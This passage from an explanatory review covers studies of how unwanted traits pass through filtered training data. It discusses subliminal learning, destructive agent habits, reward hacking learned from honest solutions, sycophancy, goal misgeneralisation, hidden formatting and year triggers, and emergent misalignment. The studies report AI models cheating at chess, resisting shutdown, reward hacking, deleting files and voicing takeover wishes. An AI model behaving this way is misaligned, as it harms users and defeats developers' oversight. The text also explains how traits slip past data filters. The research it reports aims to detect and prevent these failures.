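In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment on open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except such numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They never gave the student the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as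 what its favourite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* recounts the best-known version of the experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed on a preference for owls to another copy of itself. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour this way. The transfer happened even with a very strict filter, which admitted only three-digit numbers.

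### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters, and their theory suggests why. In a simplified example, a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its liking for cats is a + b, and its tendency to write the digit 7 is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises both parameters to 1, so its liking for cats rises to 2 and, as a side effect, its tendency to write 7 rises to 1. The student also starts with both parameters at 0 and learns only to write 7 as often as the teacher. This raises a to 1, which also raises the student's liking for cats to 1.

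In a student with different wiring, the tendency to write 7 might be −a. That student would match the teacher by lowering a to −1, which would make it dislike cats.

The same reasoning applies to a model with billions of parameters. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let g be the slope of some output, such as the score for the digit 7, with respect to the parameters at the shared start. The teacher and student then differ on that output by about g·Δ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters move by

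η (g·Δ) g

The inner product of this move with Δ is η(g·Δ)², which is never negative. The step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change, whichever output the student is learning to match. If the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step, the student's step will strengthen the trait or leave it unchanged.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof, which holds only near the shared starting parameters, gives no guarantee for a long training run once the teacher has moved far from them. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the ten. The student started from the same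 parameters and learned only to match the teacher's other three outputs on pictures of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training steps that matched the extra outputs also improved digit recognition 78 per cent of the time, but only slightly. The directions that improved matching and digit recognition were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small shared component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10 per cent of digits. A milder remedy, keeping the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, only reduced recognition to 49 per cent. Developers can remove the shared component only if they already know which trait to look for.

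*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives two further predictions for the same kind of network. More extra outputs should transfer more of the skill, and random noise should work better than realistic pictures because it activates more of the network. The paper's experiments supported both predictions, so a developer can't assume that meaningless data is safer than meaningful data.

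### How general the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers was trained and tested with the same system prompt. When the prompts differed, the figure was 0.9 per cent.

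*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer in three models when training updated all the parameters, and none with the simplest form of gradient descent. Later experiments contradict both findings. According to *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the effect appears at every LoRA rank, and in full fine-tuning, given the right learning rate and enough data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in a small model using both full fine-tuning and simple gradient descent. So the effect isn't limited to LoRA, though it still depends on the system prompt and can fail for other reasons. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompting the teacher passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to pass on a whole statement such as "AI is superior to humans".

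Tang and colleagues also tested how much a teacher and student must have in common. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models, whose versions differ in their random starting parameters or the order of their pretraining data, and OLMo models, which have a different design. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students that named the animal more readily than every control | Median increase in those students' probability of naming it |
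|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The low percentages are still far above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, although it is usually much weaker without one. These models are tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed training long enough to damage their general command of language.

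To find what carried the preference, the team counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, ignoring order and context. These lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect, so what carries the preference seems to vary between models. For Pythia, the result explains why the filter fails. A filter that reads one list at a time can't identify numbers to reject, because the signal lies in how often each number occurs across the whole set.

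Ordinary prose can carry traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a student model acquired its teacher's preference from faithful paraphrases, even when the meaning of the text opposed it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing favourable views of New York City, Catholicism and Stalin between different model families through normal-looking text. Hints that survived the filter may partly explain that kind of transfer, since related work found associations with the trait still in the text.

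The effect can also cross from text to pictures. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained a student on numbers and used it as the text encoder of an image generator. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often than before, though preferences for colours and styles did not carry over. A developer who filters every training picture could still introduce a preference through the encoder.

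### Agents that learned to delete files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more practical case in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. Their teacher was an *agent*, a model that acts by calling software tools, and it had a habit of deleting things. They created it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks whose correct solution was to delete something, such as a spammer's account. The teacher then produced 400 plans for harmless tasks that never called for deletion, such as writing a report. A filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "clean" or "drop". They trained the student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the remaining plans.

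The teacher tried to delete things so often that the filter removed 84, 39 and 68 per cent of its plans in three runs. The researchers then gave each student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and let it choose between a destructive tool and a milder one. In another version, the student could investigate first and its actions took effect.

| Model | First action destructive, without investigating | Episodes ending in destruction, with investigation |
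|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the increase in the middle column has nothing to do with the trait, because it also appears in students of harmless teachers. Training on short plans taught these students to act at once, sometimes destructively. When they could investigate first, they destroyed things far less often than the deletion-prone teacher's student, who kept the habit. The averages are uncertain, since the three students averaged in the 35.5 per cent figure scored 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. On tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, students in nearly every group obeyed at least 97 per cent of the time.

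Dang and colleagues then had a second language model look for any hint of deletion in the plans that had passed the filter. It rejected only one plan. Students trained on the remaining plans were destructive 41.8 per cent of the time, so the extra check had not weakened the habit.

The filter may itself have carried some information, because the choice of surviving tasks reflected the teacher's bias. It removed every plan for some tasks, leaving 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 tasks in the three runs. Students tended to be more destructive where fewer plans survived, but this could be due to chance or to some teachers having a stronger bias. In larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and students still picked up the habit. At 14 billion parameters, 33.1 per cent of the student's first actions were destructive, compared with 3.8 per cent for the original model.

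Dang and colleagues did not find what in the data passed on the habit. The plans that survived the filter contained milder actions than the plans from the teacher trained on reversible actions, so a student that copied the visible choices would have become more cautious. They conclude that developers should test how teachers and students behave in ambiguous situations as well as inspecting the data. Their results support this, because every inspection they tried passed data that produced a destructive student.

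### Larger datasets and hidden traits

A small trial can also miss a trait that appears at full scale. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on number data from teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's animal grew more than its preference for any other animal in only two of the 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, this happened in 14 cases.

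More varied data, not just longer training, caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the training set at 60,000 rows and changed only how many were distinct, students trained on more distinct examples showed stronger preferences. We would expect this if each example carries a faint signal mixed with noise, because averaging over more independent examples reduces the noise and keeps the signal.

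Training on examples from a teacher instructed to be evil produced a similar rise. On 300 questions, automated judges rated 2.0 per cent of a control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7 per cent for a student trained on 10,000 of the evil teacher's examples and 33.7 per cent for one trained on 40,000. Testing only the smallest dataset would therefore have led a developer to underestimate the problem by about a factor of three. Human judges, who did not know which student had written each answer, gave slightly higher figures. When asked for a wish, the student trained on 40,000 examples responded that it would eliminate the laws restricting it.

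Developers can look for such a trait in the trained student instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a model's internal activity before and after training to reveal the new behaviour. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in the parameters, without needing to know the trait beforehand. A single teacher produces several datasets for different tasks, and each dataset fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model. The hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills change them by different amounts.

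Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of some skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but dividing each average by the variance of the movements gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill. The method uses this principle to estimate a direction in parameter space. Developers can then exaggerate the change in that direction and read the model's output, or remove the change. In experiments with animal preferences in a Qwen model, Egan and colleagues recovered the preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of ability on the tasks.

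The method returns a direction even when there is no harmful trait to find, so people still have to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that varies between datasets or is tied to a skill. Egan and colleagues consider an inconsistent trait less worrying because students won't reliably inherit it. This is only partly reassuring, since a habit of deleting files could do serious damage even if it appeared in only some kinds of work. Amjith and colleagues propose another method that needs only the parameters of one trained model. It identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that never appeared in the generated pictures.

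### Honest solutions that taught cheating

In 2025 researchers increased reward hacking in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it only on honest solutions. They used simple programming problems with several tests, one of which had a wrong answer. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, and doing so counted as a hack. In one problem, a function to find the smallest of three numbers had to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0 to pass the incorrect test.

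The researchers told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even by special-casing, because otherwise it would get no reward. With this prompt it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and used a language-model judge to help select honest ones. They then checked the selection by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 solutions. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

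On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers trained it on honest solutions and kept the encouraging prompt, it hacked less often. The mismatch between the two prompts therefore caused the increase. The encouraging prompt had influenced the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and the filter removed only the bad answers. In half of the reasoning passages in the training set, the model mentioned test cases. In 32 per cent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noted that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a special case to pass the faulty test and then wrote the correct function.

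The researchers think training reinforced this reasoning, so the model began to consider hacking without being told to, and sometimes hacked. Penalising hacks instead of discarding them wouldn't obviously prevent this, because the honest solutions would still contain the same reasoning.

Selection is an alternative explanation. When a problem is easy to hack, the model may hack it, and the filter then discards that solution. The surviving solutions would come disproportionately from problems where the model thought about hacking but found it awkward. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this effect, because a problem drops out completely only if all ten are hacks, but doesn't eliminate it.

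Subliminal transfer could also contribute, since GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, however, training without the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers conclude that subliminal transfer cannot be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues' later finding of transfer between different models weakens that inference, but reinforced reasoning is the more natural explanation because the training data contains open discussion of tests. A better test would be to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which the researchers had not yet done.

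The mixed results suggest that the outcome depends on how often a model hacks before this training. If it hacks often, training on honest answers makes it more honest, and this can outweigh the effect of the reasoning. If it rarely hacks, there is less hacking for the answers to correct, so the reasoning can matter more. The experiment covers one kind of programming problem and a very small training set, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

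## Several rules that fit the same examples

Training can also go wrong when the filter leaves nothing unwanted in the data, because a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. The shop's eighty polite replies all answer letters about late parcels, so they fit the rule "be polite to customers whose parcels are late" just as well as "be polite to every customer". The two rules differ only for letters about something else, such as a broken teapot.

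Examples *underdetermine* a rule when several rules fit all of them and differ only on inputs missing from the training data. Suppose we sort letters by whether they concern a late parcel, whether they are abusive and whether they are in English, which gives eight kinds. If the archive contains five kinds, all with polite replies, a rule could prescribe a polite or a rude reply to each of the other three, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the archive. If a filter removes every letter of one more kind, the number of rules doubles to 16.

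Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of which rule a learner will favour:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)

When both rules fit the examples equally well, the fraction is 1, and the learner keeps favouring whichever rule it favoured before. Another thousand polite replies about late parcels would leave the fraction at 1. Neural networks follow Bayes' rule only loosely, but the formula shows why more examples of the same kind don't help the learner choose between the rules.

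### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

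They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still runs and jumps competently but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. An agent that fell into a pit would instead show a failure of capability. Their formal definition requires that the agent earns little reward while behaving in a way more probable for something pursuing a goal than for an arbitrary, unoptimised policy. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, not what happens inside the network.

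A test score can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests the small difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to move well, but the coin's position never changed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze where the agent learned to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the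 cheese had to appear across a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's position.

A few examples can therefore settle which rule a system learns, but only if the rules call for different behaviour in those examples. Developers have to think of the wrong rule before they can look for such examples, and a filter may remove them. For instance, a filter for "successful driving" would reject a recording in which a driver swerves round a child and hits a fence, though it separates "avoid people" from "stay in lane" better than any uneventful trip.

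It is also hard to predict which rule a system will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

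### Checking an answer or agreeing with it

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues created a similar ambiguity for a language model in 2025. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some problems the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. Every reply in the training data was true, but the replies fit two rules. One was to check the user's answer and confirm it if it was right, and the other was simply to agree.

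The trained model got better at finding greatest common divisors and at finding the remainder after a division, a related operation that the training data never mentioned. It also became more likely to confirm wrong answers. The researchers counted a wrong confirmation only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. The tendency spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medicine. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs.

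No reply in the dataset was false, so filtering for truth or honesty would not have caught this problem. The dataset had no examples of users being wrong. When the researchers added replies that corrected users' mistakes about capital cities, the model still agreed with wrong answers about divisors. Only corrections of mistakes about divisors stopped it. In a second experiment, they used a few hundred examples of good behaviour to compare ways of confining bad medical advice to medical questions. Mixing these examples into the training data was not enough. Penalising the model for drifting from its original outputs on them worked better, though every method somewhat reduced performance on the task.

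### Flags that never change

In 2026 a team of researchers tested whether training a model to do what it already does changes anything. They used pairs of behaviours that match on every training prompt but differ on the test prompts. For one pair, each training prompt contained an ordinary question and a tag with the instruction to answer in English, so "follow the tag" and "always answer in English" both produced an English answer. In the test prompts, the instruction in the tag was to answer in Spanish.

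The model was usually a version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters. Before training, it followed the tag. After training on the English prompts, it often answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish. The researchers counted this as a change of rule only if the model kept more than 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They later also required it to keep 90 per cent of its scores on harder tests of reasoning and instruction-following.

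They compared four training methods, and fine-tuning on another model's answers was the most effective at changing the rule. The others were fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers (self-distillation) and two forms of reinforcement learning with different reward functions. Each also changed the rule in some cases. Under the stricter ability tests, self-distillation compared better than before because it did less damage to other skills. Subliminal learning doesn't explain the results, because the model that supplied the answers followed the tags too.

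The rule changed most reliably when the prompt contained a *flag*, a value that selects one of two instructions. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, and then gave a value of x. In training, x was always below 0.9, and afterwards the model usually wrote like a child whatever the value of x. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples did not prevent this, even when they made up 90 per cent of the training data.

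The researchers suggest a partial explanation based on linear regression. Suppose a model starts with the rule y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₂ is the flag. Training continues only on examples with x₂ = 0, so the correct answer is always 3x₁. It also uses *weight decay*, a small penalty on large parameters. The loss is

average of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 3x₁)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Because x₂ is always zero, w₂ has no effect on the first term. That term keeps w₁ near 3, while the penalty shrinks w₂ towards zero. If λ is 0.01, the step size is 0.1 and x₁² averages 1, each step multiplies w₂ by 0.998. It falls from 2 to 0.27 after 1,000 steps and to 0.005 after 3,000, while w₁ settles at 2.97. The prediction at (1, 1) therefore falls from 5 to about 3, although predictions on the training examples hardly change.

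A similar thing happens if the flag is always 1 and the model also has a constant term. The penalty is smallest when the flag's effect of 2 is split equally between w₂ and the constant. The prediction at (1, 0) then rises from 3 to about 4, because the constant adds half of the flag's effect to every prediction.

The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Writing like a child about cakes doesn't use a model's knowledge of chemistry either, so weight decay should erode that knowledge too, yet most of the model's other abilities survived. They also considered whether the model saves work by ignoring an instruction that never varies, but they could not say in advance what would save work. Ignoring the flag might also improve the model's fit to the training answers by removing a small chance of misreading the flag. That can't explain why self-distillation works, since the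 model already fits its own answers as well as it can.

### Variety and wording

Varying the instruction in training often preserved the original rule. If the tag varies between English, French and German, the model has to read it to answer correctly, and it then also obeys a tag that asks for Spanish. But tags for English, British English and Scottish English did not preserve the rule, presumably because a model that always writes some kind of English satisfies all three.

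| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tag: English | Tag: Spanish | Ignores the tag and answers in English |
| Tag: Spanish | Tag: English | Follows the tag |
| Tag: English, French or German | Tag: Spanish | Follows the tag |
| Tag: English, British English or Scottish English | Tag: Spanish | Ignores the tag and answers in a form of English |
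| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Follows the instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Ignores the instruction and mentions plants |

Swapping English and Spanish reversed the result. This might be because Qwen was trained on much more English than Spanish text, but the researchers found this explanation unsatisfying, and it doesn't account for the results with elephants and plants. Flags changed the rule much more often than plain instructions that asked for the same behaviour. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to adopt the new rule. The researchers doubt that any short theory will predict the individual results.

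They ran these tests because ignoring the flag would sometimes be welcome. Suppose a model behaves well in every situation its developers can train on and badly in some situation they can't reproduce. Training on the good behaviour might then replace the rule "behave well in these situations" with "behave well everywhere". The experiments show that this can happen, but developers would have no reliable way to predict whether it would.

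### Training that selects a policy

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, by contrast, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which good training in one situation destroyed good behaviour in another. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on school science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half of the answers came from a character called Alice, who answered correctly on A and refused on B. The other half came from Bob, who did the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as Alice and as Bob about half the time each, whatever the label.

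The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the two sets contained the same questions. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model answered as Bob and refused everything labelled A.

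To explain this, they treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of answering as Alice and as Bob. Training changes only these weights, and a policy gains weight if its reward on the training questions is above the mixture's average. If Alice scores 0.6 on A and Bob scores 0, the average starts at 0.3, so Alice's weight grows and Bob's shrinks. Bob's good record on B doesn't affect the weights. The paper proves that in this idealised setting, all the weight eventually goes to the policies with the highest reward in training, however badly they behave elsewhere.

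In another version, the researchers labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions moved most of the weight to the policy that stopped at 2025, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the one that stopped at 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who updated this model every year with new examples of good answers would still find that it refused the next year's questions.

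Variety did not help here either when, in a third version with six labels and twenty policies, the researchers trained on three labels at once. The model learned to answer questions with those three labels and refuse questions with the other three. Qwen could already follow a tag for a new language, whereas no policy in this mixture answered questions with all six labels, so training could not select one.

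Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such neatly separated policies. But less tidy versions may be common. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that when fine-tuning data has a consistent pattern, such as a fixed system prompt, a model can learn a behaviour only for inputs with that pattern. (Inoculation prompting means requesting an unwanted behaviour during training to keep it from spreading.) So if a feature never changes in training, the model can learn to ignore it or to show the trained behaviour only when it is present, and the training examples fit both outcomes.

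### Rules broader than intended

Training can also teach a rule that covers far more than the developers wanted. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model's answers to unrelated questions then included wishes to harm people and take over the world. This is called *emergent misalignment*. In the original study, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked as interesting, and about 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

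The insecure code fits the rule "write insecure code", but it also fits the rule "behave badly". Filtering out the insecure code would have prevented the problem, so the finding is not an argument against filtering. But it raises the question of how obviously bad the examples have to be.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested milder examples. Their dataset, School of Reward Hacks, contains 1,073 short conversations. In each one, a user sets a task and explains how they will score the result, and the assistant produces poor work that scores well. It might fill an email with polite phrases because the user is counting them. The tasks were harmless, and a language-model judge had removed replies that were dishonest or gave dangerous advice.

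OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned to exploit other kinds of scoring and tried to cheat in 94 per cent of chess games. It also sometimes resisted shutdown, encouraged users to poison their husbands and fantasised about dictatorship. These broader effects were generally rarer than after training on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but they appeared even though the training data had been screened for the types of harm that earlier studies had linked to emergent misalignment.

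### Old bird names

In later experiments, Betley, Cocola and colleagues produced broad changes in behaviour with examples that almost any filter would accept. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a species of bird and the assistant gave a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century, giving the number of US states as 38 and citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When they trained it to name only Israeli dishes, its political answers became partisan in favour of Israel.

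The researchers call this *weird generalization*. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts about a person's life and tastes. Each fact was harmless and true of many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and the model adopted his persona. The researchers could also hide the effect by giving these examples unusual formatting and mixing them with ordinary, helpful answers, which made up 97 per cent of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that formatting.

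The researchers trained a model only on benevolent goals, matching those of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. The model adopted murderous goals when a prompt said that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the same actor plays a murderous robot. Neither the year nor any murderous goals appeared in the training data. The model had apparently learned to play the character, whose behaviour in the first film it had already learned from earlier training.

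To explain the bird experiment, Betley and colleagues compare three rules: act like a modern assistant, act as if it is the nineteenth century, or act that way only when asked about birds. The training examples nearly rule out the first. If a modern assistant gave an archaic name one time in a hundred, the probability of 208 in a row would be 10⁻⁴¹⁶. The other two rules fit the examples equally well, so the choice between them depends on which the model favoured before this training. Its pretraining data contained many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who spoke that way only about birds.

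The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they say such results may be hard to predict. In a related experiment, some training runs learned a hidden pattern perfectly and others failed, though they differed only in their random seeds.

### Disagreement about the cause

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute a common view among researchers that emergent misalignment is the adoption of a bad persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each test prompt was to its average representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to be evil. They conclude that the fine-tuned model hasn't switched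 persona as a whole.

The format of the training data mattered too. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average across all models and datasets. They also challenged earlier claims that misalignment corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar, but the direction from insecure code was almost at right angles to the medical one.

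These results are good evidence against a complete change of character, but they fit milder versions of the persona account, in which the bad persona appears mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The correlation probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation.

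Others doubt how stable the effect is. In an experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent reversal came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the same model between misaligned and aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment also change substantially when the same outputs are scored with different judges or thresholds, and calls the cause of the broad generalisation "contested".

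Even training only on good answers can cause some broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some. This may be partly because any further fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count misalignment as emergent only if a model trained on insecure code is more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code.

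### Whether stopping early prevents it

By that measure, emergent misalignment is uncommon and often avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. For each of these seven runs, they identified the last saved version of the model that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that version had already learned 93 per cent of the task. It had learned at least 90 per cent in five of the runs, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two.

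*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* suggests a less favourable trade-off. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. They converted each rate to a *probit*, which is its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations (50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes about 1). The results then fell close to a straight line:

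probit(rate on another subject) = α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)

Changing the training time, learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along the line. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice on 90 per cent of medical questions also gives it on 70 per cent of questions about home repairs. Stopping training earlier might reduce the home-repair figure to 31 per cent, but the medical figure would fall to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment rose as the training loss fell, under every learning schedule they tried. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, even with a constraint designed to prevent it.

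The two findings may apply to different tasks. Writing insecure code is far from answering questions about life, so a model could learn to write such code before its answers to those questions changed. Medical advice and advice about home repairs are much closer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on medical data made the wanted and unwanted learning harder to separate. Their criterion is also lenient, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

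Mukherjee and colleagues found that, among models that had learned the training subject equally well, updating only three of the model's last layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects. The same method did not reduce the spread of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users. A model trained to be sycophantic on one subject was about equally sycophantic on the others, whichever layers the researchers updated.

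### What favours one rule over another

A network is more likely to learn a simple rule than a complicated one that fits the same examples, but it is hard to say which rules are simple for a network. Betley and colleagues cite a study of models trained on malicious medical advice. To fit the training data equally well, the rule "give bad advice about medicine" needed larger parameters than "give bad advice", which suggests that the broader rule was simpler for the model. In another study, researchers trained small networks on data that fit two different mathematical operations, and could not find any measure of simplicity that always predicted which one a network would learn.

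What a model has already learned also affects which rule it learns next, as the bird names suggest. Brown and Young studied this with 108 maze agents, most of which they trained to seek one object and then another. After the second stage, features of the first object still attracted the agents, even when the second object didn't share them. If both objects were red, training strengthened the agents' preference for red and taught them less about the second object's shape. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

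These were small networks in toy mazes, but there is similar evidence from language models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model under a prompt that gave it the persona of a competitor. When the researchers first trained the model to respond to this prompt as it normally would, the reward hacking it then learned under the prompt spread much further beyond the persona. Their measure of how well the reward hacking stayed confined to the persona fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A behaviour seems more likely to become part of a model's usual persona if the model learns it while acting as that persona.

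Varied training examples can rule out a wrong rule, as the random coins and mixed language tags did, but they can also make a broad rule more likely. When Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the coding tasks in their dataset, it did not become broadly misaligned. It became broadly misaligned only after training on a wide variety of tasks, including badly written poems, perhaps because a habit limited to code no longer fit the examples. Developers therefore want examples that vary in everything except the property they hope to teach. If all the examples share something else, such as users who are always right, the model may learn that too.

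Including the reason for a behaviour in the training data may help when developers can't provide enough varied examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that adding the reason improved generalisation in toy models, as it had in earlier work on alignment. The shop could add a note to each of its eighty replies saying that every customer deserves courtesy. A model that learned to write those notes might also be polite about the broken teapot.

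## When a system's own mistakes become its inputs

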